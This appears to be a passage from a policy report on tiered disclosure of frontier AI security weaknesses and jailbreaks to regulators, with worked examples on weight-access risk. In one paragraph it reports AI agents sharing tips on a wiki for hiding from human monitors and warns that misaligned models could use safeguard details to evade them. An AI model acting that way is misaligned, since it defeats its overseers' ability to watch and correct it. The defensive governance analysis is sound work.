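Developers also share some findings with each other. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement that lets members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If our developer told the Forum about its reset page, a competitor with the same product could block its own page that afternoon. Members would benefit from pooled reports without creating a government file, but the Forum cannot order them to fix a server.

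## Whether sector practice fits security findings on frontier AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to let outsiders see the unfixed weaknesses that AI laws do not require developers to report. These proposals borrow from accounting, banking and other regulated industries, but methods designed for a bank may not suit a company whose most valuable asset is a file that a thief can copy.

### Who would see the full report

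In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims, including how well developers protect their models from theft. The developer's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would receive a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

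A full report with recommended fixes could contain level 3 or 4 detail about unfixed weaknesses. To limit copying, auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, much as US bank examiners now read the most sensitive documents at the bank. Those precautions protect the evidence during the audit, but they don't protect a copy of the report that a regulator keeps.

The thoroughness of the audit matters too. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they recommend as a minimum for all frontier AI, auditors largely take the company's word. At the second, auditors gather direct evidence over several months and can detect basic failures of security controls. The researchers very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit and $1 million or more for a second-level one, which leading developers could easily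 afford.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes three hypothetical compliance regimes and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. Under the strictest regime, which would need an act of Congress, developers would regularly scan their networks for known weaknesses and send the results to a government institute. Testers from the National Security Agency or CISA could also attack some developers' systems and report what they found. A developer with deficiencies would receive a corrective plan, with deadlines of perhaps 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. Fixed deadlines would avoid the problem seen in Australia, where firms decide for themselves what "timely" means.

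The scan results are the weak point of this design. They normally identify machines and their flaws, so the institute would hold level 3 detail on every covered developer in one place. It could probably supervise nearly as well by collecting only counts of open weaknesses by severity and age, and reading the scans at the developer's offices. Scans can also miss weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the payment card industry in which some scanners failed to detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

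The other two regimes are voluntary, so a developer with poor security could stay out of both. In one, developers would need a security authorisation to sell to the federal government. In the other, an industry consortium would certify its members and publish the results.

The RAND study also found good evidence against relying on attestation alone. For years, US health-care providers and defence contractors largely vouched for their own security. Government auditors who checked samples of them found that many lacked basic protections. A level 0 report from an AI developer deserves similar caution.

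### Which details to hold back

A regulator does not need every detail of a developer's defences, and some details are much more dangerous than others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research. It distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A developer can generally describe its alignment practices without revealing a vulnerability. But describing a specific monitoring system, how the developer tests it, or how the developer protects models from theft could help an attacker find weaknesses.

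They therefore recommend high-level summaries for the public and more detailed reports for regulators or trusted outside groups. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use their models.

A misaligned model might read these reports, a risk with no equivalent in banking. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model could use information about safeguards to evade them. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange tips about hiding from human monitors. A developer should keep details of its monitoring out of any document its models can search, including its copy of a report to a regulator.

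Outside scrutiny can still be worth the risk. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix weaknesses that its own staff had missed.

### Protection for early reports

A developer that reports a weakness before fixing it also creates evidence against itself. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warned that a company may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help prove negligence.

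*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where the same problem came up. The 22 experts there were discussing models of how AI could cause harm, rather than weaknesses in a developer's network. They supported tiered disclosure, with general insights for a wide audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who disclose a risk in good faith before a mitigation exists. Some wanted a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation, because companies may hesitate to tell a regulator directly.

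Swire's 2001 objection applies here, because a company that escapes liability by filing a report has less reason to fix the problem. A narrower protection would avoid this. A court could disregard a developer's November report of a weakness but still hold the developer liable for leaving the weakness open until March. Brundage and colleagues similarly want protection for auditors and researchers to depend on responsible conduct and to leave no gaps in liability.

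| Proposal | What the public would receive | What a regulator would receive | Likely level for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Summary endorsed by the auditor | Full or lightly redacted report | 3 or 4 |
| Reports on internal models | High-level summary | Details of safeguards, access and use | 2 or 3 |
| Tiered sharing of risk models | General insights | Detail that depends on its mandate and clearance | Varies |
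| Strictest RAND regime | Yearly report without names; names of some developers that fail to comply | Scan results, test results and security plans | 3, or 4 after a government test |

### Jailbreaks and repairs that never end

All the reporting regimes for banks assume that a weakness will eventually be fixed. That may not hold for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. After a developer blocks one, someone may find another the next day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of the four frontier models tested. A regulator that recorded each one separately could have hundreds of entries for a single model, while a single entry for "susceptible to jailbreaks" might stay open until the developer retired the model.

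Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, since a developer may quickly block one class while the model remains vulnerable to others.

A regulator could therefore keep two kinds of record. The record for a particular jailbreak method would list its severity, the deadline for blocking it and the date the developer did so. The record for the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks would list the next review date and a measured result, such as how many hours skilled testers needed to find a new universal jailbreak. If that figure rose from five hours to 50, the regulator would know that the safeguards had improved, even though the record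 was still open.

The earlier break-even calculation gives another reason to treat general susceptibility differently, because the only benefit of a report in that calculation was a faster repair. Where no repair exists, sending technical detail to a regulator adds the risk of a leak without saving any time. A regulator might still demand compensating measures, such as closer monitoring or limits on who can use the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Officials making such a decision need to know what the jailbreak lets people do, but they could learn this from a demonstration without keeping the prompt.

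The prompt itself is level 4 detail, and it is unusually easy to misuse because anyone with an account can try it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers public comparisons of how well models resist jailbreaks, adds that publishing prompts would damage the test because developers might train their models on them. It recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

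### Where to report a jailbreak

Researchers often have no good way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the agreements prevent researchers from telling governments or other developers, even after a fix. Other companies may not respond to reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

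Telling only one developer is often not enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that systems from different developers may share the same vulnerability. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers take part without a non-disclosure agreement and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks on a common scale and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. The researcher who found a jailbreak would wait a limited time before publishing so that developers could respond. The CERT Coordination Center does similar work. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI reports to the center.

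The proposal would help most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Notifying governments at once creates extra copies of the prompt before a fix exists, so the clearinghouse should probably send the prompt to the developers, who need it to block the jailbreak, and give officials only the severity, the affected models and the expected date of a fix.

### Too few developers to hide among

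The Bank of England can publish pooled test results because many firms take part over time. Pooling works less well for frontier AI because there are few developers. The strictest RAND regime includes a yearly report on common security gaps that leaves out developers' names, but readers might be able to work them out. For example, if a regulator supervised six developers and reported that one had an open, high-severity weakness in access control, readers who knew that only one developer was audited that quarter could infer which one it was.

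The developers can infer even more, because each knows its own results. If the regulator reports two open weaknesses and one developer has both, that developer knows its five competitors have none.

However, naming the vulnerable developer helps an attacker less than naming a vulnerable power company would, because everyone already knows which few companies build the leading AI models. An attacker who tried the six developers in random order would need 3.5 attempts on average to reach the vulnerable one, so the name would spare him two or three. That matters if each attempt takes months and might expose him, but a list of weak power companies would spare him many more.

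A regulator could reduce the risk further by publishing figures only for repaired weaknesses, or by combining several years. It could also leave out any category that affected fewer than three developers, though with only six developers this might leave almost nothing to publish. Delaying publication seems the better choice. The number of repairs that missed their deadlines, published a year later, would still put pressure on the industry but would be of little use to an attacker.

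### Stolen weights and state attackers

A bank can cancel a stolen card and reset a password, but a developer cannot retrieve a copied set of weights or switch the copy off. The greater harm this can cause is not in itself a reason for developers to tell regulators less than banks do. In the break-even calculation, making the theft ten times as harmful multiplies both the benefit of a faster repair and the harm from a leak by ten, so the highest acceptable chance of a leak stays the same, about 4.3% for a detailed report under the original assumptions.

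The theft of model weights cannot be undone, which strengthens the case for reporting weaknesses early. A regulator can help prevent a theft only if it learns of the weakness before the weights are copied. Stolen weights lose some of their value as freely available models catch up, but a thief could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

A bigger difference is who the attackers are. Foreign governments have strong reasons to want frontier models, and Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives alone will make developers defend against these governments. A state can also spend years trying to get into a regulator's files. If this raises the chance of a leak to 20% and the other assumptions stay the same, a detailed report would raise the overall chance of exploitation from 8.6% to 18.7%. A category-only report would lower it to 6.9%.

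A state that can break into a regulator may also be able to break into the developer without help, in which case a stolen report would be less useful to it. That does not justify storing detailed reports carelessly.

The RAND regime would use testers from the National Security Agency because they would know how to attack a developer the way a state would. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, and thieves have stolen its collection of unpatched flaws before, so a foreign developer would have good reason to refuse such a test. CISA, which does defensive work, would be easier to trust.

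### Few people to read the reports

Mitch and colleagues warn that governments may lack the expertise to regulate fast-changing AI systems. A regulator that cannot understand a report gains little from it but still has to protect it.

The EU's AI Office is better prepared than its size might suggest. According to Pisonero Hernández, most of the 40 or so staff in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the office. If the unit supervised ten developers, it would have about four people for each, though they would also cover subjects other than security.

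Checking whether a developer met a deadline takes little expertise. Judging whether the deadline was reasonable takes more, and confirming a repair takes the most. A small regulator could track deadlines itself and send outside auditors to check the repairs. But qualified auditors are also scarce, and one who works for several developers could become another target for theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest having different auditors examine different parts of a company, which would limit what each one knows.

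A small staff at the AI Office is a reason to ask for short reports. If the office received hundreds of raw scans every quarter, it might overlook the one weakness that mattered.

### Categories that are already public

Naming a general category of weakness may reveal little, because attackers already know the main ways to steal a model. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from reading that some AI developers give too many employees access to their weights. An earlier RAND report describes five levels of security for model weights and suggests protections for each, so attackers can already see which protections a developer might lack. Charnock and colleagues openly discuss theft, sabotage and misuse by insiders.

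An attacker gains more from learning that a particular developer has a weakness now and expects to fix it in January than from learning about that type of weakness, which is already public knowledge. Regulators can therefore publish general lessons fairly safely, as APRA does for Australian banks, but should keep their records of which developers have unfixed weaknesses confidential.

### One finding at five levels

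Suppose an auditor finds on 2 November 2026 that 400 accounts can copy the weights of a developer's newest model. Some belong to employees and others to software, and only 40 need this access. Nobody appears to have misused it. The developer plans to finish redesigning its access controls by 31 January.

| Level | Contents of the report | What the regulator could do | What an attacker would gain |
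|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A statement that the developer has a program to control access to weights | Check that the program exists | Almost nothing |
| 1 | One high-severity weakness, open | Ask when the repair is due and whether others are overdue | Confirmation that a serious weakness exists |
| 2 | Excessive internal access to weights, high severity, due 31 January | Demand a temporary restriction and follow up on the due date | The type of weakness and how long it may last |
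| 3 | The storage system and the groups of staff with access | Check each group's need for access; look for the same fault at other developers | A much shorter list of systems and people to target |
| 4 | The auditor's full record of how he confirmed the access | Repeat the test after the repair | Most of the work of planning a theft |

The number of accounts with access to the weights is between levels 2 and 3. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access to their internal models, and how senior they are. A similar count for the weights would help a regulator because it should fall from 400 towards 40 as the developer removes access. An attacker would learn from it that many accounts could be used to reach the weights, but not which ones. Until the weakness is fixed, the number belongs in the confidential report.

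This weakness is easier to reduce than the bank's faulty password-reset page because the developer does not have to wait for a vendor's patch. It could remove 300 accounts in an afternoon. Its main reason not to would be that the access is convenient for researchers, and a company racing its competitors may not want to slow its researchers down. Pressure from a regulator is likely to help here because the developer can fix the weakness but may not want to.

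Invented numbers can illustrate the possible benefit. Suppose the 400 accounts together create a 0.1% daily chance of theft, with each contributing equally. If the developer does nothing until 31 January, the chance of theft over the 90 days is 8.6%. If a level 2 report leads the regulator to insist that the developer remove 300 accounts after ten days, the chance falls to about 3.0%, even if the full redesign takes just as long.

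Suppose the level 2 report leaks on the first day and doubles the daily chance of theft. The chance of theft over 90 days is then about 5.8%, which is still lower than without a report. If a level 3 report leaks and multiplies the daily chance by 20, as in the earlier example, the 90-day chance is about 45%. The level 3 report would do more harm than good if its chance of leaking were above 13%. These figures assume that the developer removes the accounts, so the regulator has to check that it does.

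The regulator could check a fix without storing the details of the weakness. An examiner could read the access list at the developer's offices on 3 November and return on 13 November to check whether the developer had removed 300 accounts. A hash of the first list would let the examiner detect later changes to it. The regulator's file would need only the category, the severity, the two account totals and the dates.

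If a reported weakness came from a fault in a cloud product that several developers used, the regulator could ask for the product's name, warn the other developers the same day, and delete the name once every affected developer had fixed the fault.
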